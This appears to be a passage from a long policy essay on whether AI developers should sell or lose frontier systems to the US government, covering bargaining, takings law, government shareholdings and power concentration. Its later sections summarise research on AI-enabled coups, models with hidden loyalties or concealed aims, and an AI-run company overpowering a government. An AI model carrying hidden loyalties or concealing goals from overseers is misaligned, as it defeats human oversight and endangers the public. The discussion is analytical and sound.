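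The hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers. Suppose three providers would have to collude to steal it, and each has an independent 50% chance of exposing the theft. If the theft is detected, each pays a $10 billion penalty. They would escape detection one time in eight, so each provider's expected gain is an eighth of its one-third share of the secret's value, and its expected loss is seven eighths of the penalty. Collusion pays if the secret is worth more than $210 billion, so a $900 billion system wouldn't be safe. Above such a limit, the seller can still do better by disclosing part of the secret than by disclosing nothing. But a penalty deters providers only if someone will impose it, and a government that had ordered them to open the hardware wouldn't fine them for obeying.

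### What the government would be buying

In 1906 the Wrights asked Britain for $100,000 for one airplane with instruction, and another $100,000 for the data needed to build more. A government buying AI should also distinguish between a system and the knowledge needed to build others, because weights lose value as better systems appear. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. If exclusive control lost value that quickly, it would be worth between 225 and 450 after a year, down from 900. The decline might be slower, since a system can still analyze satellite pictures after a better one appears. But a government that wanted to stay ahead would also have to buy the ability to build the next system.

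Much of a company's ability to build leading AI models depends on the knowledge of researchers who can quit. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a leading AI company, argues that coercion would damage what the government was trying to acquire. Companies have no reliable recipe for a leading model, and a handful of researchers can determine whether a company leads or falls behind. These researchers can easily join a competitor, because California doesn't enforce agreements that would stop them, and many are already rich.

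In jhallard's scenario, the government first compels access to an existing model, which competitors overtake within months. It then demands a newer model without its built-in refusals. The staff deliver it slowly, and three or four important people leave. Managers spend their time reorganizing, while investors and customers start to worry about the government's next move. The government rescues the company in return for control, but by then the company is no longer among the leaders.

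If this is right, the developer has a stronger bargaining position. Suppose a taking would leave the government with a damaged company worth only 500. The government's fallback would fall from 240 to 80, and the price would rise from 510 to 590. If the damaged company would be worth less than the 300 the government would have to pay, the threat to take it wouldn't be credible.

Some evidence supports jhallard's view. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with enormous pay packages but still hadn't caught up when jhallard wrote, which suggests that a good team is more than a collection of good people. But those researchers moved voluntarily, so a friendly purchase could run into the same problem. The two-sided model leaves out the staff, who could still refuse to work for the government after an exclusive sale and might have to be paid part of the price to stay.

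Staff might also stay after a compelled sale, because doing the same work elsewhere would require enormous numbers of chips. Some would also accept a government employer if they believed in the purpose. Szilard disliked the military's role in the Manhattan Project but kept working on it.

AI may make the question less important by replacing many of these people. jhallard accepts that a company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is much harder to coerce than one with 15 executives overseeing automated research. PitchBook reported that Anthropic was merging more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and the company's October 2026 securities filing said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A small group of researchers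 may remain essential for a long time. But if this trend continues, a government that waits could take over a company with less damage, and the developer's bargaining position would get worse each year.

### What the expected price does to earlier investment

The price a developer expects also affects whether it builds the system. Suppose a project costs 300 and has a 50% chance of producing the system in the example. If the developer could only keep the system, its expected return would be 200, so it wouldn't start. If it expected to sell at 650, its expected return would be 325, so it would go ahead. If the threat of a taking lowered the price to 510, its expected return would be 255, so it wouldn't start.

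The prospect of a sale can lead a developer to build a system it otherwise wouldn't, while the fear of being underpaid can deter it from building one. Losing the project would be bad if the system would mainly cure diseases, but perhaps good if nobody yet knew how to control it. A high price is especially dangerous if the government intends to buy only one system. The second developer to finish might then get nothing, so each has a reason to skip safety tests to finish first.

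Governments may have underpaid inventors in this way before. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that the US government used its power as the dominant buyer of aircraft to commandeer the pioneers' patents in 1917. It pushed the owners into a patent pool that cut the Wright patent holder's royalty to 1%. In the same year, Congress treated 5% as a fair royalty on an enemy-owned patent, as they wrote for Oxford University Press (2014). The usual account is that the government had to step in because patent disputes were holding up the industry. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) defends that account and calls one of Katznelson and Howells's major claims inaccurate.

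Investors in AI companies already know about the risk from government. Before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also listed the Pentagon dispute as a risk, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). Investors bought the shares anyway, and the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). This is evidence against jhallard's prediction that threats alone would start to deprive a developer of funding, though investors might have paid even more without the threats.

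If a government promised a generous price for any system in danger of theft, the developer would have less reason to guard it. Arrow observed a similar problem with fire insurance, which weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires. Insurers deal with this by covering only part of a loss, and a government could pay less to a developer with poor security.

Patent buyouts are an attempt to design such a payment in advance. The government buys an inventor's patent and lets everyone use the invention, so the inventor's reward doesn't depend on charging users. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed setting the price by auction and occasionally selling the patent to the highest bidder, so that bidders would bid seriously. Letting everyone use a dangerous AI system, or occasionally selling it to a private bidder, would be reckless. But a government could promise beforehand to pay an independently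 assessed price, and only for a system that met a safety and security standard. If developers believed that later governments would keep the promise, they would have less reason to fear underpayment and less to gain by rushing out an unsafe system.

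## Compensation under US law and government shareholdings

If the government takes the system without making such a promise, the US Constitution sets the minimum price. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation, which courts usually measure by fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. *Constitutional Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, explains that this measure takes into account the property's most profitable uses but excludes any special value the property has only to the taker.

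In the bargaining example, the system was worth $900 billion to the government and $400 billion to the developer. A court would probably award about $400 billion, or more if another private buyer would have paid more. An award of $400 billion would be far below the $650 billion that the two sides would have agreed on without a threat.

### Model weights as property

The government could copy a model's weights and leave the developer's copy in place, so it may not be obvious that the government has taken anything. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the company's pesticide safety data and use them when judging competitors' applications. The data had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million.

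In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. A secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so disclosure would destroy Monsanto's property even though the company could still use the data. Model weights and unpublished training methods are probably trade secrets too. But a secret stops being property once it is public knowledge, so a developer whose weights had already leaked would have little to claim compensation for.

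Monsanto still lost much of the case. The Court found no taking of data submitted before October 1972, because the government had never promised to keep that data secret. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, companies knew from a new law how EPA would use their data, and the Court said that submitting data on those terms in exchange for permission to sell "can hardly be called a taking."

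Monsanto couldn't rely on the general law that punishes officials for disclosing trade secrets without authorization. A developer should therefore get a written promise of secrecy before it shows officials an unreleased model, for example through the 30-day channel that the June 2026 executive order set up.

The *Monsanto* ruling also suggests that Congress could obtain a lot from developers without paying, perhaps by requiring them to deposit their weights with an agency before releasing a model. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government couldn't demand part of a raisin crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. Transformative AI is closer to pesticides than to raisins in the hazard it poses, but handing over weights is more like giving up part of a crop than submitting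 safety data. It isn't clear which precedent a court would follow.

Even a developer with a good claim usually couldn't use the Takings Clause to keep its system. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the trial judge shouldn't have blocked EPA, because the company could sue for payment afterward. The developer would get money instead, perhaps years after losing exclusive control of the system.

### A tugboat and the government's own need

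A case about a tugboat could reduce the developer's award further. In March 1942, Cors bought a 47-year-old tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875, then spent about $5,700 and a lot of his own labor on repairs. That October, a wartime agency requisitioned it to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. A lower court valued the tug at $15,500 and found that $5,000 of this came from the wartime boom in harbor traffic and the government's demand for vessels.

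In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that when the government took Cors's tug, it didn't have to pay for any increase in value that its own special need had created. The majority called such an increase a "hold-up value, not a fair market value." It would deduct any increase due to the government's need for vessels of that kind, earlier takings of similar vessels, or the likelihood of another taking, but not any increase due to Cors's repairs. The lower court hadn't separated these causes, so nearly seven years after losing his tug, Cors still didn't know what he would be paid.

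Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, thought nobody could separate them. When the government took some tugs, the rest became more expensive because harbor companies needed them. The same would have happened if a private company had bought those tugs. On this view, the higher price was a real market price that any buyer would have had to pay.

The rule is easy to apply to an AI system in a sudden crisis. If private buyers would pay $400 billion for a system, and investors then bid it up to $600 billion because they expect the army to need it urgently, the award would be $400 billion. The rule is harder to apply if the government was already a major customer. Suppose half of that $400 billion value came from ordinary government contracts. The majority in *Cors* excluded value from "special or extraordinary demand", so the developer could argue that routine purchases still count. The government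 could reply that the contracts and the taking came from the same need. The award might be anywhere between $200 billion and $400 billion.

The developer is in the weakest position if the state is the only acceptable buyer. A system that is mainly good at breaking into computer networks might be worth a great deal to an intelligence agency, but the developer couldn't safely sell it to the public or lawfully sell it to a hostile state. Almost all of its value would therefore come from the government's need. The Court also said that market value isn't the best measure in every case, so a judge might award the cost of building the system instead. Still, compensation would probably be lowest for the systems most central to the argument for a transfer, which would also give the developer a worse fallback in voluntary talks.

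The government might restrict an AI system's release before taking it, which would shrink the private market and lower the system's value. American courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned taking itself, but a fall caused by a genuine safety rule would probably reduce the compensation. It could be difficult to tell the two causes apart if the same officials were responsible for both the restriction and the taking.

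Judge Learned Hand, who helped advise the wartime agency on compensation, gave the best defense of the rule. He asked what would happen if a small group controlled all of a vital commodity, such as food during a shortage, and society had to pay whatever price the shortage produced. A developer could fairly answer that it created its system, whereas Cors did nothing to create the shortage of tugs, and the Court did let Cors keep the value his own work added. But the developer's work may be worth 900 to the government only because of military needs, and a court following *Cors* would probably exclude the value those needs add.

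### Seizure without authority from Congress

The Takings Clause requires payment for a taking, but it doesn't give the president power to order one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman returned the mills after the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't take them over without authority from Congress, which had rejected a similar power in 1947.

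A president who sent agents to take a developer's weights without authority from Congress would probably lose in court too. But the steel case took almost two months. In that time the government could copy the weights and use them, and a later order to delete the copies would be hard to enforce.

Congress could authorize a taking at any time. A 1948 provision of the Selective Service law already lets the president take over a plant or other facility that refuses certain military orders, in return for "fair and just compensation". Truman didn't follow its procedure when he seized the steel mills in 1952. No court has decided whether the provision could apply to an AI developer, whose most important product is a file.

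### Narrower powers

The government can also use laws that compel something less than a transfer of ownership.

| Law | What the government can compel | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Patent use, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Use of a patented invention by the government or its contractors, without the owner's permission | "Reasonable and entire compensation", for which the owner must sue |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Secrecy about an invention in a patent application | Compensation for damage from the secrecy and for any government use |
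| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Filling government orders before those of other customers | The contract price, usually what other customers pay for a comparable order |

The patent law would help the government very little with a trained system. It allows officials to use an invention but doesn't make the owner deliver anything. A patent has to explain how the invention works, so a national laboratory could use a patented training method without the developer's help, but it couldn't get the weights that way. Developers can also keep their best methods as trade secrets, which this law doesn't cover.

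Secrecy orders have a similar gap. They apply only to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, so a developer can avoid them by not applying for one. The government can renew an order each year for as long as it thinks disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who wants compensation has to prove the damage, which is difficult when potential customers were never allowed to hear about the invention.

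The Defense Production Act is more useful to the government, which is why Hegseth could plausibly threaten Anthropic with it. A priority order would work well with hosted access. If chips were scarce, the developer would have to serve the military first, and the act would protect the developer from lawsuits by customers who had to wait.

It is less clear that the government could use a priority order to obtain a version without the developer's limits. The rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude for unrestricted use, though the Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering the same model under a different contract. The act also once let the president requisition property outright, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

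### Patent awards in atomic energy

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the government a monopoly on the material for atomic bombs. It also banned patents on inventions useful only for making that material or for atomic weapons, and canceled existing ones. In return, inventors could seek payment through a Patent Compensation Board.

The act had just abolished the market, so officials couldn't use market prices to set compensation. The act directed them to consider how useful, new and important an invention was, and whether federal money had paid for the research. They could also consider what the inventor had spent.

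Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome patented a way to produce radioactive substances using slowed neutrons. The US government used the method during World War II to make plutonium. In 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission awarded the group $300,000, about 0.015% of the roughly $2 billion that the Manhattan Project cost.

A similar board could set a price for an AI system that only the state may own. It would have a clearer test than a judge who had to imagine a private market that no longer existed. But an AI developer spends far more than Fermi's group, which did its research with a few people and little equipment, and repaying only the cost of a successful system wouldn't cover the failures. In the earlier investment example, if the government paid only the 300 that a success cost, the expected return would be 150, so no investor would fund the project.

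### The cost of taking a whole company

Taking a leading developer would be enormously expensive. The figures that *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) gives for a possible shareholding imply that Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in July 2026. After its first day of trading, November 19, it was worth $1.75 trillion, nearly twice as much.

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so Anthropic alone would cost a quarter of a year's budget. That price is almost nine times the $200 billion that Congress manages for research and development, according to Schneier on Security. Congress could borrow the money, and the government would own a valuable business in return. But if jhallard is right that researchers would leave, the business would lose value soon after the purchase.

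A public share price doesn't fully settle what the company is worth. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). The company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about a week. If rumors of a taking caused such a change, a court applying *Cors* would have to work out what the price would have been without them.

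The government could take one system and leave the company in private hands. This should cost much less than taking the whole company, but investors don't trade shares in a single model, so the price would be harder to estimate. The developer might also lose customers and staff if it lost the system. US law often doesn't compensate owners for such indirect losses, and the statute in *Cors* expressly excluded them. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), however, the army had taken over a laundry for several years. The Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay for the loss of customers, because the army had prevented the owner from serving them. A developer that had to give up its only working copy of a system could make a similar argument.

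### Proposals for government shares

A smaller stake would cost far less, and some companies have offered to give shares away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report described in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). On June 5, 2026, Trump said AI companies might make the American public a partner, and that people would like AI more if they shared in its success. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It would be a beautiful thing."

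In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to do the same. A 5% stake in Anthropic was then worth $48.25 billion, and would have been worth about $87.5 billion at the end of the company's first day of trading. According to Deutscher, the government might need an act of Congress to accept the shares. The government wouldn't owe compensation for a true gift, but a company under threat of regulation might not feel free to refuse.

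A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The shares would give the government votes and board seats as well as dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the president would appoint a seven-member board, subject to Senate approval, to run the sovereign wealth fund holding the shares. The fund could not sell the shares or use the money to bail out AI companies. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work so that the tax applied only to the AI part.

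Sanders estimated that the fund would initially pay about $1,000 per person each year, or $340 billion for roughly 340 million people. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, so the fund would have to own nearly $7 trillion of shares to pay that much. That is about eight times the value of half of Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading. The money would also have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies weren't making a profit. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

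Taxes don't usually count as takings, so calling the transfer a tax could avoid the need to compensate shareholders. Opponents would probably argue that taking half the shares of selected companies is a taking even if it's called a tax. They might also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The courts may never have to decide because, according to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

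Dario Amodei has suggested sharing the gains in a more conventional way, through taxes. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government could tax AI companies or raise the tax on capital gains, and use the money for income support. A tax on profits would raise money for the public without making the government a shareholder.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticized the Sanders bill from the right. He joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about job losses. But he warned that nationalization would bring companies and the government even closer together, and that officials might use AI to control information and watch Americans. His warning applies more to Sanders's plan than to OpenAI's, since a 5% stake would give the government little control unless the shares carried special rights.

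By early December, no one had yet announced an agreement for the government to own part of OpenAI or Anthropic. But federal shareholding had grown quickly elsewhere. In June the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the number of businesses in which the government held stakes at roughly 20. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) later described the total as unprecedented.

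Trump was also considering a government stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and raised the possibility publicly on November 24 (EconoTimes, *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia*, 2026). A week later he still hadn't proposed it to the company, and no size or price was public (EconoTimes, *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against it (Charles, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026).

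The idea of government shareholdings could outlast Trump's presidency. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported in October that progressives were already considering how they might use such stakes after the 2028 election. A developer that gives shares to one administration should expect a later one to have different aims for them.

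### Buying companies after a market failure

The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government wait to acquire AI companies until they are cheap. They argue in Schneier on Security that OpenAI and Anthropic might do a lot of good without ever being good investments, because their models are expensive to train and soon face free competitors. Under their proposal, a failed company's research side would become a national laboratory, and its data centers would be run like public utilities.

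Waiting until a company fails would greatly reduce the compensation problem, because its fair market value would then be low. The government might be able to buy the business from its creditors without compulsion. Schneier and Sanders also don't want the public to pay for generous exits for executives or investors.

Their plan could drive away staff, though, because they would bring pay closer to civil service levels and let unhappy researchers leave. Those researchers might have few places to go if competitors had failed too, but otherwise the government could lose the people who made the company worth rescuing. Waiting for a failure also does nothing to protect the weights beforehand, when a company short of money might cut its spending on security. In any case, Anthropic was far from failing in the markets at the end of 2026.

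### What a shareholding transfers

A passive stake transfers only some of the right to profits and none of the other three parts of ownership. Even if the shares carried votes, a 5% stake would rarely be enough to change the outcome of a vote. Sanders's plan would also transfer decision rights, since holding half the votes and board seats could allow the government to block a release.

A government can get decision rights without a large share of the profits. To win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto certain decisions, such as closing a factory. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials veto a model's release or the sale of its weights.

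None of these arrangements directly makes theft harder. The developer would keep the weights in the same data centers, with the same staff and guards. A government with half the votes could insist on more spending on security, but it could do that without owning shares. Shares distribute the gains from AI, but they don't solve the problem of theft, which is what leads a developer to consider selling its system for safekeeping.

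### When the regulator shares the profits

A government that owns shares may also become a worse regulator. Suppose it owns 5% of Anthropic when the company is worth $1.75 trillion, and officials are considering a safety rule that would lower the company's value by 10%. The rule would reduce the value of the government's stake by $8.75 billion, which would give officials a new reason to reject it, though they might still adopt it.

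AI companies may welcome government shareholdings. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. OpenAI first proposed a stake more than a year before the government delayed its GPT-5.6 model, so the delay can't have been the original reason. Still, reports of the company's 5% offer came days after the delay, which makes the offer look like a bargain for better treatment.

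The government already has some of this conflict, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a company makes $100 in profit, the government gets $21. If the government also owned 5% of the shares, it would be entitled to about $4 of the remaining $79, bringing its total interest to about $25. With half the shares, its total interest would be $60.50. A small stake in every leading developer would therefore add much less to the conflict than Sanders's bill would.

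A stake in only one company also gives officials a reason to favor that company over its competitors. They might approve its models sooner or give it more military contracts. Altman's proposal that every leading company should contribute 5% would reduce this problem, as long as later companies had to contribute on the same terms. But the government would still have an interest in protecting the whole industry from costly rules.

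The government could put its shares in an independent fund whose managers had no say over regulation or contracts. This would make favoritism harder, though officials would still know that their decisions affected the fund's value. The government would also give up the influence that Sanders wants from the shares. Under his plan, board members would be expected to block harmful decisions, but the public's payments would depend on the same companies making money.

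## Whether a transfer to the state concentrates power

A government that owns shares in a developer may regulate it badly, but it doesn't have the developer's system. Buying the weights would add that system to the soldiers, police, spies and power to tax that the government already has. Critics think rulers with all of these would no longer need other people's cooperation, so they doubt premise 4 of the argument for selling, which was that the transfer does no greater harm of its own.

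Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will process arrests and analysts who will read intercepted messages. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders, and within hours legislators voted to end martial law. The refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A president with robot soldiers that always obeyed him might have kept martial law in place.

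Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can examine 1% of returns closely. A leader who wants it to harass the opposition has to pull auditors off other work, and some of the auditors will guess why. With AI auditors, the office could examine every critic's return, find real mistakes in many of them and lawfully prosecute those critics.

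But the need for cooperation has never been a reliable check. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some took very few people. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites these cases in studying how a small group could use AI to seize power. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't resist, so AI could make a coup possible even if the army weren't fully automated.

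### AI that obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, which the models of early 2025 were not. They identify three risk factors for a coup carried out with such systems. The most obvious is an AI workforce that obeys one person.

A transfer to the state can concentrate power even if nobody is plotting a coup. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state is the army's lawful commander, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both his orders and the law, but in the rush they never settle which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

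More time might not solve the problem. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each call the other's orders illegal, and lawyers will disagree about who is right. Generals may not want weapons that judge for themselves which orders are legal, but weapons that never do so will obey whoever gives the orders.

A ruler who took power this way would also be hard to remove. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could eventually replace even his allies.

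### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve the government while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at the developer is the person most likely to arrange this, so it endangers the buyer as well as the public. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, an executive could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the one after it, and so on, until a government put a later model in charge of weapons.

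Researchers have already trained models that conceal an aim until they can act on it, though in early 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to discover. Finding a hidden aim depends partly on what investigators can examine. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A government that bought only the weights could inspect them but would lack the training data, so a careful buyer would also ask for the data and the training code.

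### Exclusive access to dangerous abilities

A small group could also gain power through abilities that nobody else has. It could use far better hacking tools to take control of an army's robots without ever being in command of them, and it might use far better political advice to find legal ways around a constitution.

Davidson and colleagues expect access to the strongest AI systems to narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to build them. Within each company, fewer people may be able to use them, because AI will have replaced most researchers and because managers will restrict the most dangerous abilities. A chief executive could demand an exception to these restrictions by citing productivity, and a president could demand one by citing national security.

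For now, leading American developers are often only weeks apart, which limits this danger. That could change if AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. If that happened, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT.

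The risk factors also make one another worse. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to the president into the army, and then which of those systems would go along with a coup.

### What a sale or a license changes

The effect on all three risk factors depends on who has the weights and what else they control.

| Risk factor | Exclusive sale | License | Developer keeps the system |
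|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | The government can retrain the system to obey its leader, who also commands an army | The same if the government has the weights; with hosted access, the developer can refuse | Executives can make the company's own AI workforce obey them, but they have no army |
| Hidden loyalties | A loyalty that someone at the developer inserted enters the government with the system | The same, though a government that licenses several systems can use one to check another | The loyalty stays out of the government but could spread through the company's products |
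| Exclusive access | Passes from executives to officials | Both have the system, so each has some idea of what the other can do | Executives have it and may hide how capable it is |

An exclusive sale removes one danger by taking the system away from the company's executives. But the executives could start building another, and the officials who receive the system have far more force at their disposal. The sale could also move a system with a hidden loyalty from a company, where it can do limited harm, into an army.

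Licensing a system to a government creates another copy that thieves could steal, as calculated earlier. But the extra copy also helps guard against a coup, because it leaves somebody else with the means to resist. A developer that thinks only about theft will therefore choose too few holders. For the most dangerous abilities, Davidson and colleagues want several trusted bodies to have access, such as auditors and representatives of both the legislature and the executive, without a general release. They also want armies to use systems from several independent developers when developing their AI. A government that bought one system and relied on it for everything would lose that protection.

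### Secret development and the White House

The danger is greater if hardly anyone knows that the system exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announce a leading ability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of a company with AGI to keep quiet for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop.

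A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe. An even smaller group of company leaders and selected officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and if the system worked as intended, they would have enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo used to think the answer was to make sure good people built such a system first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

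Kokotajlo argues that company leaders would tell the White House about the project even if they wanted power for themselves. If they didn't, an employee might reveal it, and an alarmed president might shut it down. If they had already told the president that the technology was dangerous and that they needed help keeping it from China, he would see the employee as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit the employee. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and he wouldn't want to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak the information.

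That message to the president is almost exactly the argument for selling. An honest developer worried about theft and a developer looking for a powerful accomplice would both send it, so the president can't use it to tell them apart. A developer could do more to show good faith by also telling congressional leaders of both parties and letting outside researchers test the system before any sale.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish what their internal models can do, explain publicly why they think those models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. The weights would stay secret. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner as a result, but he thinks China will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, while Soviet spies were reporting on it to Stalin.

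A commenter on the essay replied that telling the president would only move the power from the company to him, and that if the developers went public instead, the government would take over whatever democratic process they set up. The reply is convincing about telling the president alone, but less so about wider disclosure, because it assumes that Congress, the courts and the public would all fail to act on what they learned.

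### Companies and states as routes to domination

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note with weakly held conclusions, argues that the first AGI project would be least likely to end up ruling the world if a private company ran it, because the company's government would start with far more force, could monitor the company and could take control if the company became too powerful.

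Nobody in the same country has the kind of power over a government project that the government has over a private company. Other countries might restrain the project by threatening war or withholding the equipment needed to make advanced chips, but these are much more dangerous ways to stop an abuse than sending inspectors to a company's office.

The note argues that if the first project might become a world government, it would be better for governments to run it, preferably several democracies together. Companies design their governance for running a business, and nobody has tested it on political power. A chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. The note also predicts that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, probably in a hurry, which is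 a reason to negotiate a transfer early.

Forethought's preference for governments depends on democratic institutions controlling the project. If a president used the system to escape their control, the country would have a dictator, just as it would if a chief executive had seized power. The comparison therefore gives a developer a reason to sell to a government that can control its leader and to refuse one that can't. The note deliberately leaves out many other considerations, so it doesn't claim that government control is better overall.

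### The power of a private owner

People who object to a transfer can overlook how much power the developer already has. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a board with the right to do so may not dare. Companies have also sometimes acted like states. The East India Company conquered and governed much of India with its own army, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites it as a warning.

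In Davidson and colleagues' scenario for a company coup, AI replaces the staff, invents years' worth of new technology in months and runs a vast network of robot factories. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the factories make tiny drones that overpower the country's leaders. No company today can do anything close to this. But a government that left such a company alone might discover the danger only when it tried to step in.

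A company also has weaker duties to explain itself than a government does. American citizens have a right to request government records, but not a company's. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Some states, including California and New York, have passed laws on what developers must disclose. The difference can be smaller than it seems, because a government can classify its work, and a listed company such as Anthropic must tell investors about serious risks.

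An owner can also keep its strongest models to itself. Drawing on more than two dozen sources for Axios, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be sold safely. Some people in the debate want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

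Internal use might well be safer for the public than release, but it would give a few executives the exclusive access to the world's most capable AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. This could come about for good reasons. The promises of restraint come from the people who would have this power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

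Some of those people are uneasy about it themselves. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei objected to a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Jacob Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned within months. According to a reporter interviewed on TPT, a public television station, Coxon had concluded that no private company can do this work safely.

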